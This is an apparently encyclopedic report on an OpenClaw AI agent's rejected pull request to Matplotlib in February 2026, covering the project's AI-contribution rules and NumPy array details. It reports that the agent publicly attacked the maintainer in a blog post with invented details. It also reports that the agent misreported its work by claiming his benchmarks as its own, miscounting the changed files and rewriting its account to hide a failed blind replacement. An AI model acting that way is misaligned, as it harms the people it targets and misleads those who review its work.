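# The closing of the MJ Rathbun pull request to Matplotlib, February 2026

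## Matplotlib and its rules on AI contributions before February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, closed a pull request proposing a small change to the library's code. An AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun had submitted it from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, in response to a task Shambaugh had prepared for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, and programmers outside the project began to argue over whether he should have rejected the code.

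Matplotlib is a Python library that turns data into charts such as line plots, histograms and contour maps, and much scientific software relies on it for figures. It began as a viewer for electrical recordings of the brain. Shambaugh put its downloads at about 130 million a month in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his account of the affair on The Shamblog. That isn't a count of users, since automated systems often download a library again each time they build something with it, but it does mean that a mistake in Matplotlib can spread widely.

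Matplotlib keeps its code on GitHub, a website where anyone can read the code and propose changes to it. Maintainers have the authority to review those proposals and accept or decline them. Matplotlib has few maintainers, and they are usually volunteers. Matplotlib's *GitHub statistics for 3.10.7 (Oct 08, 2025)* (2025) lists 32 authors and 422 commits (recorded changes to the code) between mid-December 2024 and early October 2025. Two of the 32 are automated accounts and one name appears twice, which leaves 29 people, including Shambaugh. The number of active maintainers is probably much smaller, because not everyone who writes code has the authority to accept it. The maintainers hold a weekly meeting that anyone may join, and Matplotlib (2025) recorded four attendees in its notes for 29 May 2025.

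### From an issue to a merged change

Work on Matplotlib often starts with an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and tasks. Someone reports a bug or suggests an improvement, others discuss it, and a maintainer may add labels to show what kind of work it needs. A contributor makes a personal copy of the code, changes it, and opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to add the change to the main version. Under Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines*, the contributor puts the issue's number in the description so that GitHub closes the issue automatically when a maintainer merges the change.

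The maintainers supply a form for the pull request description, on which they ask why the change is necessary, what problem it solves and why the contributor chose this implementation. They also ask for tests of any new or changed code.

Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic builds and tests. CI catches code that fails to run or breaks an existing test. It can't determine whether the change is worth having, or whether a faster line of code will confuse the next person who edits it, so a maintainer still has to read the code, ask questions and wait for answers, sometimes over several rounds. The review ends when a maintainer merges the pull request or closes it unmerged.

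Pull requests to Matplotlib take about two months to close on average and receive 2.68 comments each, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / matplotlib issue stats*, an index of activity across the project's repositories. Maintainers merged 3,462 of the 4,623 pull requests in the index, or about three in four. The index must cover only part of the project's history, because it counts fewer than 8,000 issues and pull requests combined. GitHub numbers the two in a single sequence, which had passed 31,000 in Matplotlib's main repository by February 2026. The index is still adequate as a rough guide to the pace of review.

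Some issues carry the label "good first issue". In the November 2025 version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, the project's published rules for contributors, the maintainers described these as well-documented tasks that need no deep understanding of the library's internals and that particularly suit new contributors. They advised a newcomer choosing a task to ask, "Can I independently submit a PR in 1-2 weeks?" They offered help as well. There was a monthly meeting for new contributors, and a private chat room called the incubator, where core developers guided people through their first few pull requests and would look over a draft before its formal review. Seth Larson, a developer who works on the security of Python software, gave the usual explanation of the label: maintainers leave such work undone on purpose, as a way into the project for new people. (Larson (2026), in *Automated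 public shaming of open source maintainers*, was writing about the MJ Rathbun case itself.)

Matplotlib does not generally assign issues. A contributor claims one by opening a pull request for it, and the maintainers may close later pull requests for the same issue as duplicates. A beginner who spends a week of evenings on a good first issue can therefore lose it to someone who opens a pull request sooner.

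### The rules on AI in November 2025

The guide shipped with Matplotlib 3.10.1 in early 2025, about a year before the MJ Rathbun pull request, had a section on generative AI that was one mild paragraph long. The maintainers told contributors to "be wary" of posting the output of language models as comments, because these tend to be formulaic and thin. Contributors who used AI tools as an aid had to understand the proposed change fully and be able to explain why it was the correct approach and how it improved the existing code.

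By 21 November 2025 the maintainers had made the section longer and a good deal firmer. It now came to this:

- Contributors must not post the output of language models as comments on GitHub or on the project's discussion server. ("Be wary" had become "do not".)
- Contributors who use AI as an aid in changing code or documentation must fully understand the changes and be able to explain why they are the correct approach.
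- Contributors must add value from their own competence. "Just taking some input, feeding it to an AI and posting the result" did not count.
- The maintainers reserved the right to "rigorously reject seemingly AI generated low-value contributions", in order to protect the limited time of the core developers.

The last two points were new. The pull request form also pointed to the section for anyone who had used AI, but it had no box for declaring AI use.

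Shambaugh later summarized the policy as requiring a human in the loop for any new code, someone who could demonstrate an understanding of the changes. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the November wording, but the summary is fair. The maintainers wrote the whole section for people who use AI tools as an aid, and they required those people to understand and explain their changes.

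But the section didn't mention agents or forbid programs to open pull requests. The passage on good first issues didn't reserve them for people, and it began with a remark that "any contributions are welcome". The maintainers evidently assumed that contributors were human, since they wrote about newcomers' experience and interests and invited them to meetings, but they didn't state this as a requirement. At least one other large project was more explicit before the MJ Rathbun pull request arrived. LLVM, which produces tools for building compilers, adopted a policy in January 2026 that ruled out AI tools for good first issues, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026), a secondary account that its editors compiled within days of the event.

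An agent working alone would have had trouble following the November rules. A language model writes everything such an agent posts on GitHub, so each of its replies to a reviewer falls under the ban on AI-written comments. The duty to understand and explain the change is easier to meet if the person running the agent reads the code before it is submitted and answers the reviewers' questions personally. Nobody does this when the agent finds the issue, writes the change and posts it without that person's involvement.

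The maintainers' right to reject contributions was more open to dispute. It applied to work that looked AI-generated and was also of low value, and a contributor with a working speed-up could reasonably object that the work was valuable. The maintainers would presumably have cited the clause about personal competence, which made value depend partly on what the contributor had added to the machine's output. On that reading, even correct code could be of low value. But the wording doesn't require that reading, and a contributor who read the guide carefully in November 2025 might not have learned how Matplotlib would treat a sound patch from an agent.

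### From pasted output to agents

The November rules fit the AI contributions that maintainers then knew best, in which a person copies a task into a chatbot and pastes back the answer. In an account published on 12 February 2026, Shambaugh wrote that Matplotlib, like many other open-source projects, was dealing with a surge of low-quality contributions that coding agents had made possible, and that its maintainers were struggling to keep up with the reviews. Until recently, he wrote, the trouble had come from people pasting in AI output, but in the past few weeks the maintainers had begun to see agents "acting completely autonomously". He added that this trend had sped up after the release two weeks earlier of OpenClaw and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

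MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents. A language model by itself only produces text. OpenClaw connects the model to other programs and accounts so that its text can trigger actions, such as opening a web page, editing a file or posting a comment. According to Longterm Wiki, the owner installs the software on a personal computer, links it to an outside company's model and gives it instructions through a messaging service such as Signal or Telegram. Add-ons called skills extend what the agent can do. A text file named SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, and OpenClaw feeds it to the model at the start. The owner can then leave the agent running and check later what it has done.

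Such an agent with a GitHub account can search for an open issue, write a change and submit it without a human approving any of the steps. MJ Rathbun's operator, the person who set the agent up and ran it, later came forward anonymously and described a similar arrangement. According to a follow-up post by Shambaugh, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, the agent had its own accounts and ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the operator's own files.

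OpenClaw was older than Shambaugh's "two weeks" suggests. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger had started it as a personal project in late 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot before it became OpenClaw. The crab, shrimp and lobster symbols on crabby-rathbun's profile were one reason the programmer Simon Willison thought of that software. (Willison (2026), *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, takes its title from the post it discusses.) Users rushed to OpenClaw in late January, and by the end of the month more than 180,000 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) the project on GitHub. The crabby-rathbun account dates from 31 January, ten days before the pull request.

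So the timing fits Shambaugh's description, but the size of the surge is harder to judge. In that passage he did not say how many AI-written pull requests Matplotlib was receiving or what share of them came from agents. Other reports agree on the direction but don't give a number. *Online harassment is entering its AI era* (2026), an article from early March, attributes the explosion in the number of agents online to OpenClaw's arrival, but it takes Shambaugh's case as its example and so isn't much of an independent check. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) has wider reporting. It says the most popular projects were hit hardest by low-grade AI submissions, and maintainers of smaller projects, who had fewer people to deal with them, were afraid of being next. "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this," said James Ranson, who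 maintains a project called Trickster. Matplotlib's number of downloads made it an obvious place for agents to turn up early.

### When Matplotlib banned agents

The maintainers closed the gap in the guide at some point that winter. The evidence comes from another project. On 23 February 2026 Matteo Golin proposed that NuttX, an open-source operating system, adopt Matplotlib's AI policy word for word. He pasted the text into a message to the NuttX mailing list, which Jehudi (2026) quoted in reply. Golin's copy contains the November rules, with only the name of the discussion forum changed, followed by a new paragraph. In it the Matplotlib maintainers declared it "strictly forbidden to post AI generated content to issues or PRs" using automated tools such as bots or agents, and added that they might ban users who did so or report them to GitHub.

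Matplotlib therefore added the ban between 21 November 2025 and 23 February 2026. It is unclear whether the ban was in force when the pull request was closed on 10 February, because the date of the commit that introduced the paragraph is missing.

There are hints that Matplotlib's ban on agents came after the closing. Shambaugh, defending the closing two days later, cited the requirement for a human who understands the code, although a rule against agents would have been a simpler defence if one had existed. Tim Hoffmann, another maintainer, wrote in the pull request's thread that the project expected the person running an agent to review its code, as Longterm Wiki reports. That would be odd if agents could not submit code at all. About a week after the event, Fuqua recommended the policy in *The Agentic Smack-Down* and said it allowed AI assistance so long as a human reviewed the code first.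 He would probably have mentioned a flat ban on agents, since his essay was about one.

This evidence is not conclusive. People don't always cite the strongest rule available to them, and a project can ban posting through agents while allowing AI assistance to people who post for themselves. The maintainers also had a reason to write the ban earlier, since Shambaugh says they had been seeing autonomous agents for some weeks before MJ Rathbun appeared. It seems more likely that they wrote the ban after 10 February, in response to the pull request, but a single commit with an earlier date would disprove that.

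Later descriptions do not help much with dating the rules, because they tend to conflate the versions. Axios wrote on 10 March that Matplotlib "wasn't accepting submissions from AI", which is closer to the February wording than to the November wording. The agent may have made a similar mistake. In a conciliatory post on its website, preserved by Longterm Wiki, it stated that issue #31130, the task it had picked up, was reserved for new human contributors under Matplotlib's AI policy, and it linked to the guide. The November guide contained no such restriction, though the maintainers had added one for good first issues by June 2026. When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he cited the discussion under the issue, rather than the guide, as the source of the restriction.

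## The issue: a small speed-up left for newcomers

Shambaugh wrote issue #31130 himself. He proposed replacing np.column_stack, which Matplotlib used to join arrays of numbers, with np.vstack().T, which could give the same result in less time. Both come from NumPy, the Python library that Matplotlib relies on for numerical work. He described how to make the change and included timings. According to Willison (2026), who summed up the issue as "a minor potential performance improvement", it was labelled "Good first issue".

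He probably posted it less than a day before the agent responded. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the agent's pull request, #31132, came two after the issue. Matplotlib has averaged five or six numbers a day over its fifteen years on GitHub, so at that rate a gap of two is a matter of hours. A beginner who checked the list every other evening might never have seen this issue open.

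### Two ways to build the same table

A NumPy array is a grid of numbers. A one-dimensional array is a single row, such as a = [1, 2, 3] or b = [4, 5, 6], and a two-dimensional array has rows and columns like a table. To draw a line, Matplotlib typically starts with one array of horizontal positions and another of vertical positions, which it has to combine into a two-dimensional array with one point per row. If a holds the horizontal positions and b the vertical ones, the points are (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6).

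np.column_stack builds this table directly. It makes a the first column and b the second:

```
1 4
2 5
3 6
```

The alternative takes two steps. First np.vstack lays the arrays on top of each other as rows:

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

Then .T transposes the table, so the first row becomes the first column and the second row becomes the second column. This matches the earlier result, with the same three rows of two numbers.

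SciPy's *numpy.column_stack*, an old reference page for the function, has a similar worked example and a note that np.column_stack "is equivalent to np.vstack(tup).T", where tup is the group of arrays. A newcomer who relied on that note could have broken something, because the two expressions agree when every array is one-dimensional, but the swap fails when one array has one dimension and the other has two. Rathbun (2026) reported this failure in *First Open Source Contribution*, on the agent's blog, after trying the swap. Whoever took up the issue therefore had to check what kind of arrays reached each use of np.column_stack.

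### Where the numbers go in memory

The two tables look identical when printed, but NumPy arranges them differently in the computer's memory, and Shambaugh's speed-up came from that difference.

Memory is one long sequence of slots, so NumPy stores a table as a single run of numbers. It also stores how many slots to move to reach the next row and how many to reach the next column. NumPy calls these step sizes strides.

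np.column_stack stores the example row by row, as 1 4 2 5 3 6. To do this it copies the values of a into every second slot, then goes back and copies the values of b into the gaps. Programmers call this interleaving. np.vstack copies the whole of a as one block and then the whole of b as another, which gives 1 2 3 4 5 6. The .T that follows moves no numbers at all. It creates what NumPy calls a view, a second way of reading the same slots, with the two step sizes exchanged.

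| Expression | Order in memory | Slot holding row i, column j |
|---|---|---|
| np.column_stack((a, b)) | 1 4 2 5 3 6 | 2i + j |
| np.vstack((a, b)).T | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | i + 3j |

The formulas count rows, columns and slots from zero, as Python does. In both tables, for example, the number 2 is in row 1, column 0. The interleaved version stores it in slot 2 × 1 + 0 = 2, and the block version stores it in slot 1 + 3 × 0 = 1. For arrays of n numbers instead of three, the block formula becomes i + nj and the interleaved formula stays the same.

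Copying a block is quicker than interleaving because processors move memory in chunks. A block copy fills each chunk completely, while interleaving goes over the whole destination twice and fills half of each chunk each time. With three numbers, the fixed time needed to call the functions would far exceed the difference, but with thousands the copying time becomes significant. The gain therefore depends on the length of the arrays, the processor and the version of NumPy.

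The block version stores each point's horizontal position far from its vertical one, which may slow down later code that goes through the points one by one. If a later routine requires the interleaved order, NumPy has to make a new copy, and that could use up the time saved. Measuring these effects would require timing the drawing of a whole figure, not just the stacking step.

### The benchmarks

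Shambaugh timed the two expressions with and without broadcasting, which is NumPy's way of stretching a smaller array to match a larger one. For example, NumPy can treat the number 5 as [5, 5, 5] to match [1, 2, 3]. It reads the same slot in memory repeatedly instead of writing out the extra copies. Matplotlib's code for lines broadcasts the horizontal and vertical positions against each other before stacking them, so that the two always match in length.

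The times below are in microseconds (millionths of a second) for one call.

| | np.column_stack | np.vstack().T | Time saved | Reduction in time | Speed, old = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With broadcasting | 36.47 | 27.67 | 8.80 | 24% | 1.32 |
| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 7.45 | 36% | 1.57 |

The last two columns describe the same change in different ways. Without broadcasting, the new expression saves 7.45 of the original 20.63 microseconds, so each call takes 36% less time (7.45 ÷ 20.63 = 0.36). The computer can therefore make 1.57 times as many calls in a given time (20.63 ÷ 13.18 = 1.57). With broadcasting, each call takes 24% less time (8.80 ÷ 36.47 = 0.24), and the computer can make 1.32 times as many calls (36.47 ÷ 27.67 = 1.32).

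Cutting the time by a fraction r multiplies the speed by 1 ÷ (1 − r), so a 50% reduction in time is a 100% increase in speed. The pull request gave the two results as "24% faster" and "36% faster", and nimble, a commenter on the discussion site Lemmy, objected that the correct figures for speed were 32% and 57%. The objection is arithmetically right, although programmers often don't distinguish between a reduction in time and an increase in speed, and here that made the change sound smaller than it was.

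The change saves nearly the same number of microseconds in both rows, but the percentages are far apart, which seems to be due to broadcasting. Broadcasting adds about 16 microseconds to the old expression and 14 to the new one, so the saving is a smaller share of a longer running time. Since Matplotlib broadcasts when it prepares a line, 24% is probably the better guide to the change's effect on line plots. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post on the agent's blog, gives only the figure without broadcasting, as a "36% speedup".

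That post also listed the speed-up as the result of the agent's own work, but the timings were Shambaugh's. As nimble pointed out, the pull request repeated the figures from the issue, along with the explanation about contiguous copies and interleaving. Rathbun gave the times as 20.63 and 13.18 microseconds, which match the issue to a hundredth of a microsecond. A fresh run would almost never match so closely, even on the same machine, because other programs disturb measurements this short. The agent may also have run its own timings, but these numbers aren't evidence that it did.

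The change would save seven to nine microseconds each time Matplotlib builds the table. If Matplotlib builds the table once for each line, a figure with 100 lines would take about 0.75 to 0.88 milliseconds less to prepare. Drawing such a figure usually takes at least tens of milliseconds, so a user would not notice the difference. Even with the larger saving, Matplotlib would have to prepare about 114,000 lines to save one second.

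The speed-up matters somewhat more in animation. Suppose a program shows 100 lines at 30 frames a second and every line changes in every frame. Matplotlib then builds 3,000 tables a second, and the new expression saves about 26 milliseconds of each second, or a little under 3%. Few people use the library this way, but those who do often have little time to spare in each frame.

A change this small can still be worth making in a library with so many users if it adds no maintenance work. Shambaugh evidently thought so when he wrote the issue. He reported on The Shamblog that in later discussion the maintainers decided the gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth the effort.

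### Why Shambaugh didn't make the change himself

Shambaugh could have made the change himself. Rathbun, looking through Shambaugh's record for signs of hypocrisy, counted at least seven of his performance improvements that Matplotlib had merged. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that finding a solution, benchmarking it and writing up the issue had taken him longer than making the change would have.

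He wrote up the issue for someone who had never contributed to Matplotlib. The write-up would have been a waste of his time if he had only wanted faster code. He explained that the maintainers prepare such issues so that new contributors can learn where little is at stake and still make a real improvement they can be proud of, with a maintainer's help.

The part he left undone suits that purpose well. A beginner would have had to find where Matplotlib calls np.column_stack, check the arrays in each place, edit a few lines and run the tests. Checking the arrays would have meant understanding the warning about their dimensions. The beginner would then have practised things that are hard to learn alone, such as opening a pull request and answering a reviewer's questions. The change was easy to undo if it went wrong, and nobody was waiting for it.

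Developers of the Python language had discussed the same practice years before AI agents were a concern. In 2017, one of them sent a message to their mailing list titled *Please stop fixing easy issues right now!*, urging the others to leave really easy problems to newcomers. The sender credited the idea to Brett Cannon, another core developer, who had begun to describe bugs and explain how to fix them instead of fixing them himself. The sender then tried it on four memory problems. For one of them, the sender used a script to find the test responsible and left the repair to somebody else.

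The message also helps to explain why Shambaugh's write-up took longer than the edit would have. The Python developer who sent it observed that writing the fix is usually the simplest task, and that isolating the cause is the "boring and complex" part. For #31130, that meant noticing that one NumPy function was slower than another and measuring by how much. Shambaugh did this because a beginner probably couldn't, and left a change small enough for a first attempt. The developer hoped that reserving easy fixes for newcomers would eventually bring in more reviewers, since some of the people who start with them stay on.

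Shambaugh had removed most of the difficulty to help a person get started, which also made the task easy for an agent. The issue identified the function to replace and included the replacement and the reason it was faster, all in text that a program could read. An agent that found the issue by searching for work by label would have had little left to solve.

### What the discussion said about human contributors

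When Shambaugh closed the pull request, he referred to the discussion under #31130 and wrote, as Rathbun quoted him, that "this issue is intended for human contributors". So the restriction was in that discussion by then. It is harder to establish that it was there when the agent opened the pull request.

By the agent's own count, it went from submitting the change to attacking Shambaugh in public within two hours, so someone wrote the restriction either before the submission or within two hours after it. In a later comment on the pull request, Shambaugh told the agent that it should have gathered the context before starting, and that the comments on the issue were one of several places that would have shown it why AI contributions weren't acceptable here. That implies the restriction came first. But he also listed the contributing guide among those places, and its November wording had not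 reserved these issues for people, so he may have been speaking loosely about the comments too.

Other bots had probably commented on the issue too. In its attack on Shambaugh, which he excerpted on The Shamblog, the agent complained that he "hid comments from other bots on the issue". The agent is unreliable, and Shambaugh says the same post presented invented details as fact, but this detail is plausible. GitHub leaves a marker where a maintainer hides a comment, so anyone reading the thread could see that it had happened. Comments from bots would also explain why people were discussing human contributors under an issue about array functions, because a maintainer would have been telling the bots that the task wasn't for them.

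If things happened in that order, the agent could well have seen the restriction before it began. Its complaint doesn't prove that it did, because the agent wrote the complaint after the pull request was closed, and the bots' comments and the reply to them could both have arrived while the pull request was open.

The restriction seems more likely than not to have come first, given what Shambaugh said, but only the comments' timestamps could establish the order.

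Nothing in the agent's first post suggests that it knew of any restriction. Rathbun was waiting for a review at the time, and one of its listed next steps was to look for more "good first issue" tasks "to build experience with open-source workflows". The label alone wouldn't have alerted it to the restriction, because the agent was, on a literal reading, a new contributor.

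## The code the agent submitted

The agent's first version was much larger than the change people later argued about. In a post dated 10 February, written while it was waiting for a review, the agent described copying the Matplotlib code and writing a Python script to replace all 52 uses of np.column_stack across 20 files. It uploaded the result and opened the pull request, and the CI build failed almost immediately. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files.

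Rathbun called the first attempt a "blind replacement" and conceded that it should have run the tests on its own machine before uploading anything.

### Why the build failed

The failure came from a line of code that added a column to a table, c, which had 19 rows and 3 columns. The new column came from a plain list of 19 numbers. np.column_stack treats the list as a column and puts it beside the table, which gives 19 rows and 4 columns. np.vstack treats the list as a row and tries to put it below the table. The table's rows have only 3 numbers each, so NumPy raises an error before it reaches the .T.

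A smaller case has the same problem. Suppose the table is

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
```

and the list is [7, 8]. np.column_stack gives

```
1 2 3 7
4 5 6 8
```

while np.vstack would have to put a row of two numbers under rows of three.

For cases like this the agent switched to a third NumPy function, np.hstack, which joins tables side by side:

```
np.hstack([c, d.reshape(-1, 1)])
```

Here d is the list. The reshape turns it into a table with one column, and the −1 makes NumPy calculate the number of rows. With 19 numbers in d, np.hstack joins a 19-by-3 table to a 19-by-1 table and produces a 19-by-4 table, as np.column_stack did.

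The repair is correct, but it probably doesn't make anything faster. According to NumPy's current documentation, np.column_stack turns one-dimensional arrays into columns, then joins all the arrays as np.hstack would. The agent had therefore written out what np.column_stack already does. NumPy still has to interleave the numbers in memory, which the issue was meant to avoid. Rathbun nevertheless listed np.hstack among the "faster alternatives".

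The failing line was in colors.py, according to text from the pull request that wrxd, in *Matplotlib Performance Optimization*, quoted in a short summary. Matplotlib usually stores a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue, with an optional fourth for opacity. The 19-by-3 table was therefore almost certainly a list of 19 colours, and the extra column held their opacities. (The quoted text fills that column with ones and the agent's post fills it with zeros. The build would fail either way, because the error depends only on the shapes.)

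It was lucky that there were 19 colours. With exactly three, the table would have had three rows of three numbers and the list would also have had three, so np.vstack would have worked and NumPy would have reported no error. The colours would have come out wrong, though, because .T turns the colour table on its side along with everything else. Take three opaque red points, each stored as 1, 0, 0 with an opacity of 1. np.column_stack gives

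```
1 0 0 1
1 0 0 1
1 0 0 1
```

and the replacement gives

```
1 1 1 1
0 0 0 1
0 0 0 1
```

The chart would show one white point and two black ones. A test would catch this only if it used three colours and checked the result.

### Three files or four

The pull request description gave smaller numbers than the agent's post of 10 February. It listed three replacements in three files, and the agent named the same three files in its account the next day. But someone who looked at the code found a fourth.

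| Account | Replacements | Files changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rathbun, first version | 52 | 20 |
| Rathbun, after the failed build | 9 | 4 |
| Final description of the pull request | 3 | 3 |
| nimble, reading the pull request | no count | 4 |

nimble, in *Comment on AI agent writes blog post to shame a developer*, quoted the description's "Modified 3 files" and replied that the pull request changed four. nimble was commenting on the agent's attack on Shambaugh, so the pull request was already closed and the count should apply to its last version. GitHub compares that version with Matplotlib's own code. If the agent had edited a file and then restored it completely, the file would have dropped out of the comparison, so something in the fourth file must still have been different.

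Perhaps the agent reduced the change a second time, from nine replacements to three, and left a stray edit behind. In that case, the description's only error would be the number of files.

The code may also never have shrunk below nine replacements in four files, and the description may have covered only some of them. The count of four fits this better. So does another reader's count of nine lines for the whole change, which would match nine one-line replacements. The line count isn't strong evidence, because three replacements and a few neighbouring edits could also make nine lines. The agent also had little time to write a third version, since it submitted the change, saw it closed and attacked Shambaugh within two hours.

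The fourth file may have been colors.py. The agent had repaired it with np.hstack, so a description of only the swaps to np.vstack().T would have left it out. This is a guess, because nimble didn't name the file.

The difference matters to a reviewer. The agent wrote in the description that "only verified safe cases are modified" and gave reasons for three. If there were nine replacements, a maintainer would have had to find the other six and check the arrays in each. Even for one stray edit, someone would have had to ask what it was for.

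The agent's account of its work also changed overnight. In the version dated 11 February, Rathbun did not mention the 52 replacements or the failed build, and wrote that the work began with an "analysis script to verify transformation safety", which had found three safe locations. The agent may have written such a script after the build failed, but the only script described in the earlier post made the blind replacements.

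### The false rule about two-dimensional arrays

After the failure, Rathbun set out three cases in the post of 10 February:

| Arrays to join | Agent's replacement for np.column_stack | Same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Both one-dimensional | np.vstack([a, b]).T | Yes |
| Both two-dimensional | np.vstack([A, B]).T | No, except in special cases |
| One of each | np.hstack, with the list reshaped into a column | Yes |

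The mistake in the middle row also appears in the agent's pull request. Under the rule in its description, the swap was safe when the arrays were all one-dimensional, or all two-dimensional with the same shape. The rule is wrong about two-dimensional arrays.

Given two 19-by-3 tables, np.column_stack puts them side by side, which gives 19 rows and 6 columns. np.vstack puts one on top of the other, which gives 38 rows and 3 columns, and .T turns that into 3 rows and 38 columns. Both results contain the same 114 numbers, but any code written for 19 rows would get 3 from the second method.

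Smaller square tables are more treacherous. Let A and B be

```
A:        B:
1 2       5 6
3 4       7 8
```

np.column_stack([A, B]) gives

```
1 2 5 6
3 4 7 8
```

and np.vstack([A, B]).T gives

```
1 3 5 7
2 4 6 8
```

Four of the eight numbers are in the wrong place, but both results have two rows and four columns, so a program that checked only the shape would not detect the error.

Joining two tables of n rows and m columns gives an n-by-2m table with np.column_stack and an m-by-2n table with the replacement. The shapes match only when n equals m, and the numbers match only if, in addition, swapping each table's rows and columns leaves it unchanged. This is true of square tables of all ones or all zeros, so a quick test with either kind would seem to confirm the agent's rule.

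With plain lists, np.vstack makes each list a row, and .T turns the rows into columns. A two-dimensional table already has its columns in place, so .T wrongly turns them into rows. Transposing each table first, with np.vstack([A.T, B.T]).T, gives the correct answer, but the extra rearranging would probably cancel the time saved.

NumPy's developers had made the same mistake in their documentation for versions 1.7 and 1.8, both released in 2013, where they described the two expressions as equivalent in a reference note. The language model behind the agent may have picked up the claim from that note or from one of the many pages that copied it, though nothing in the agent's posts shows where the rule came from.

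Rathbun repeated the condition more loosely on 11 February, saying the swap was "only safe when arrays have matching dimensions". But the swap fails for two 19-by-3 tables, even though their dimensions match.

### Why the three listed replacements were still correct

The description named three places in the code: Line2D.recache, Path.unit_regular_polygon and StepPatch. All three join one-dimensional arrays, so the false part of the rule did not apply to them.

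Line2D is the part of Matplotlib that represents a line on a chart, and its recache method joins the line's horizontal and vertical positions into points. Both sets of positions are one-dimensional arrays when recache joins them. If a user plots a whole table, Matplotlib makes a separate line from each column, and recache also flattens both sets of positions before joining them.

Path.unit_regular_polygon computes the corners of a regular polygon that fits inside a circle of radius 1. For a square, it makes a list of five angles, the last of which returns to the starting corner to close the outline. The cosines of those angles are the horizontal positions and the sines are the vertical ones, so the code again has two plain lists to join. These lists are so short that the new expression could hardly save any time.

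StepPatch draws stepped outlines, such as the outline of a histogram. Suppose a histogram has two bars, one of height 2 running from 0 to 1 and one of height 5 running from 1 to 2. To trace the outline from the baseline and back again, Matplotlib needs these positions:

```
horizontal: 0 0 1 1 2 2
vertical:   0 2 2 5 5 0
```

Both are one-dimensional, and either NumPy expression pairs them into the same six points, starting with (0, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2).

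The agent's description was therefore correct for every case it listed, but wrong as a general rule. Merging those three replacements would not have put wrong numbers into any chart. The rule could still have caused errors later, because programmers often look up old pull requests to see why a line of code was written as it was. Someone extending the speed-up to the remaining uses of np.column_stack could have read that two-dimensional arrays of equal shape were safe to convert, and scrambled their data.

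That assurance covers only the three listed places. If the final code contained other replacements, their safety depended on the arrays passed to them, and the agent's rule was an unreliable test of whether they were safe.

### What the agent added, and what the tests could show

The replacement, the explanation and the timings all came from Shambaugh's issue. The agent's own contribution was to find the uses of np.column_stack, work out which it could safely change, and edit them. A text search is enough to find the uses, so deciding which were safe to change was the only part of the task that needed some thought, and the agent skipped it on the first attempt. It looked into the shapes of the arrays only after CI rejected the code. It then chose at least three places where the change was safe, which is about what a maintainer would hope to get from a beginner on a first pull request, though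 a beginner might also have needed a failed build first.

Cutting the replacements from 52 to nine was a sensible reaction, but it left most of the job undone. Some of the other 43 uses probably joined one-dimensional arrays and could have been changed safely. Others may have been in tests or examples, where speed hardly matters. Rathbun did not say how many of them the agent had examined before putting them back.

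The agent added no tests. It wrote in the description that it had changed only production code, meaning the library itself, and left new tests as something to "consider" later. Matplotlib's existing tests reduced the need for new ones, because the change was meant to leave every result the same and some of those tests draw charts and compare them with stored images. If the change had scrambled a line or histogram, one of them would probably have failed. A new test would have been more useful for the mixed case in colors.py, particularly with three colours.

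Rathbun reported that "the CI now passes" after the cut to nine replacements. The only source for this is the agent itself, which was unreliable on other matters. The claim is easy to believe, though, because Rathbun admits to the earlier failure in the same post and the three listed replacements produce identical numbers. Rathbun was describing the version with nine replacements, so the statement doesn't cover a later version with only three, if there was one.

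Passing the tests would have meant that the code still ran and that the charts in the tests still looked right. It would also have been some evidence that the rest of Matplotlib worked with the new arrangement of numbers in memory. The tests don't measure running time, so a pass would not have shown that Matplotlib was faster. Neither of the agent's posts reports how long a complete figure took to draw before and after the change.

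## The closing on 10 February and who was behind the account

Shambaugh closed the pull request less than two hours after the agent opened it. He closed it because of who had sent it, so he didn't need to review the code first.

In the first sentence of his comment, he wrote "Per your website you are an OpenClaw AI agent" and added that, according to the discussion under #31130, the issue was for human contributors. The second and last sentence was just "Closing." *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, by DeepakNess, reproduces the first sentence.

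The pull request was probably open for at most an hour and a half. Rathbun wrote that everything from the submission to the public fight had happened "in the last two hours", and Longterm Wiki puts the agent's attack on Shambaugh roughly 30 to 40 minutes after the closing. The pull request may have been open for much less time, since the two hours also included writing the post that mentions them. The two-hour figure is itself rough, because a language model has no clock of its own and the command Rathbun listed for looking up the pull request covered its title, text, comments and status, but not the time it opened.

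Shambaugh closed the pull request on 10 February. The agent's attack followed about half an hour later but was dated 11 February. The agent had dated its earlier post, written while it waited for a review, 10 February, so midnight on its clock probably fell between the submission and the attack.

### How Shambaugh recognised the agent

The website in Shambaugh's comment was presumably the agent's own, which carried its blog. In an April 2026 copy of the site's About page, *About MJ Rathbun*, Rathbun claims to be "a scientific programmer with a profound expertise" in Python, FORTRAN and several other languages. The page never mentions OpenClaw or calls its author an AI. The strongest hint is a plan to earn cryptocurrency to pay for, among other things, "API access for enhanced computational capabilities", which is an unusual way for a person to describe their own abilities. (An API is a connection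 through which one program uses another, in this case probably a company's language model.)

The page may have read differently in February. Shambaugh may also have seen a blog post on the same site, or he may have used "website" loosely to include the account's GitHub profile, which had more clues. On a copy of the profile from 12 February, Rathbun offered a "Crustacean Fact of the Day" and described searching public scientific projects for small bugs to fix. The account also held a copy of OpenClaw's code. Longterm Wiki counted 28 repositories (project folders) on the account, 26 of them copies of other people's projects, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python. The account followed nobody and listed its employer as "Sea Life". The name also fits the theme, because Mary Jane Rathbun was a Smithsonian zoologist who described more than a thousand species of crustaceans.

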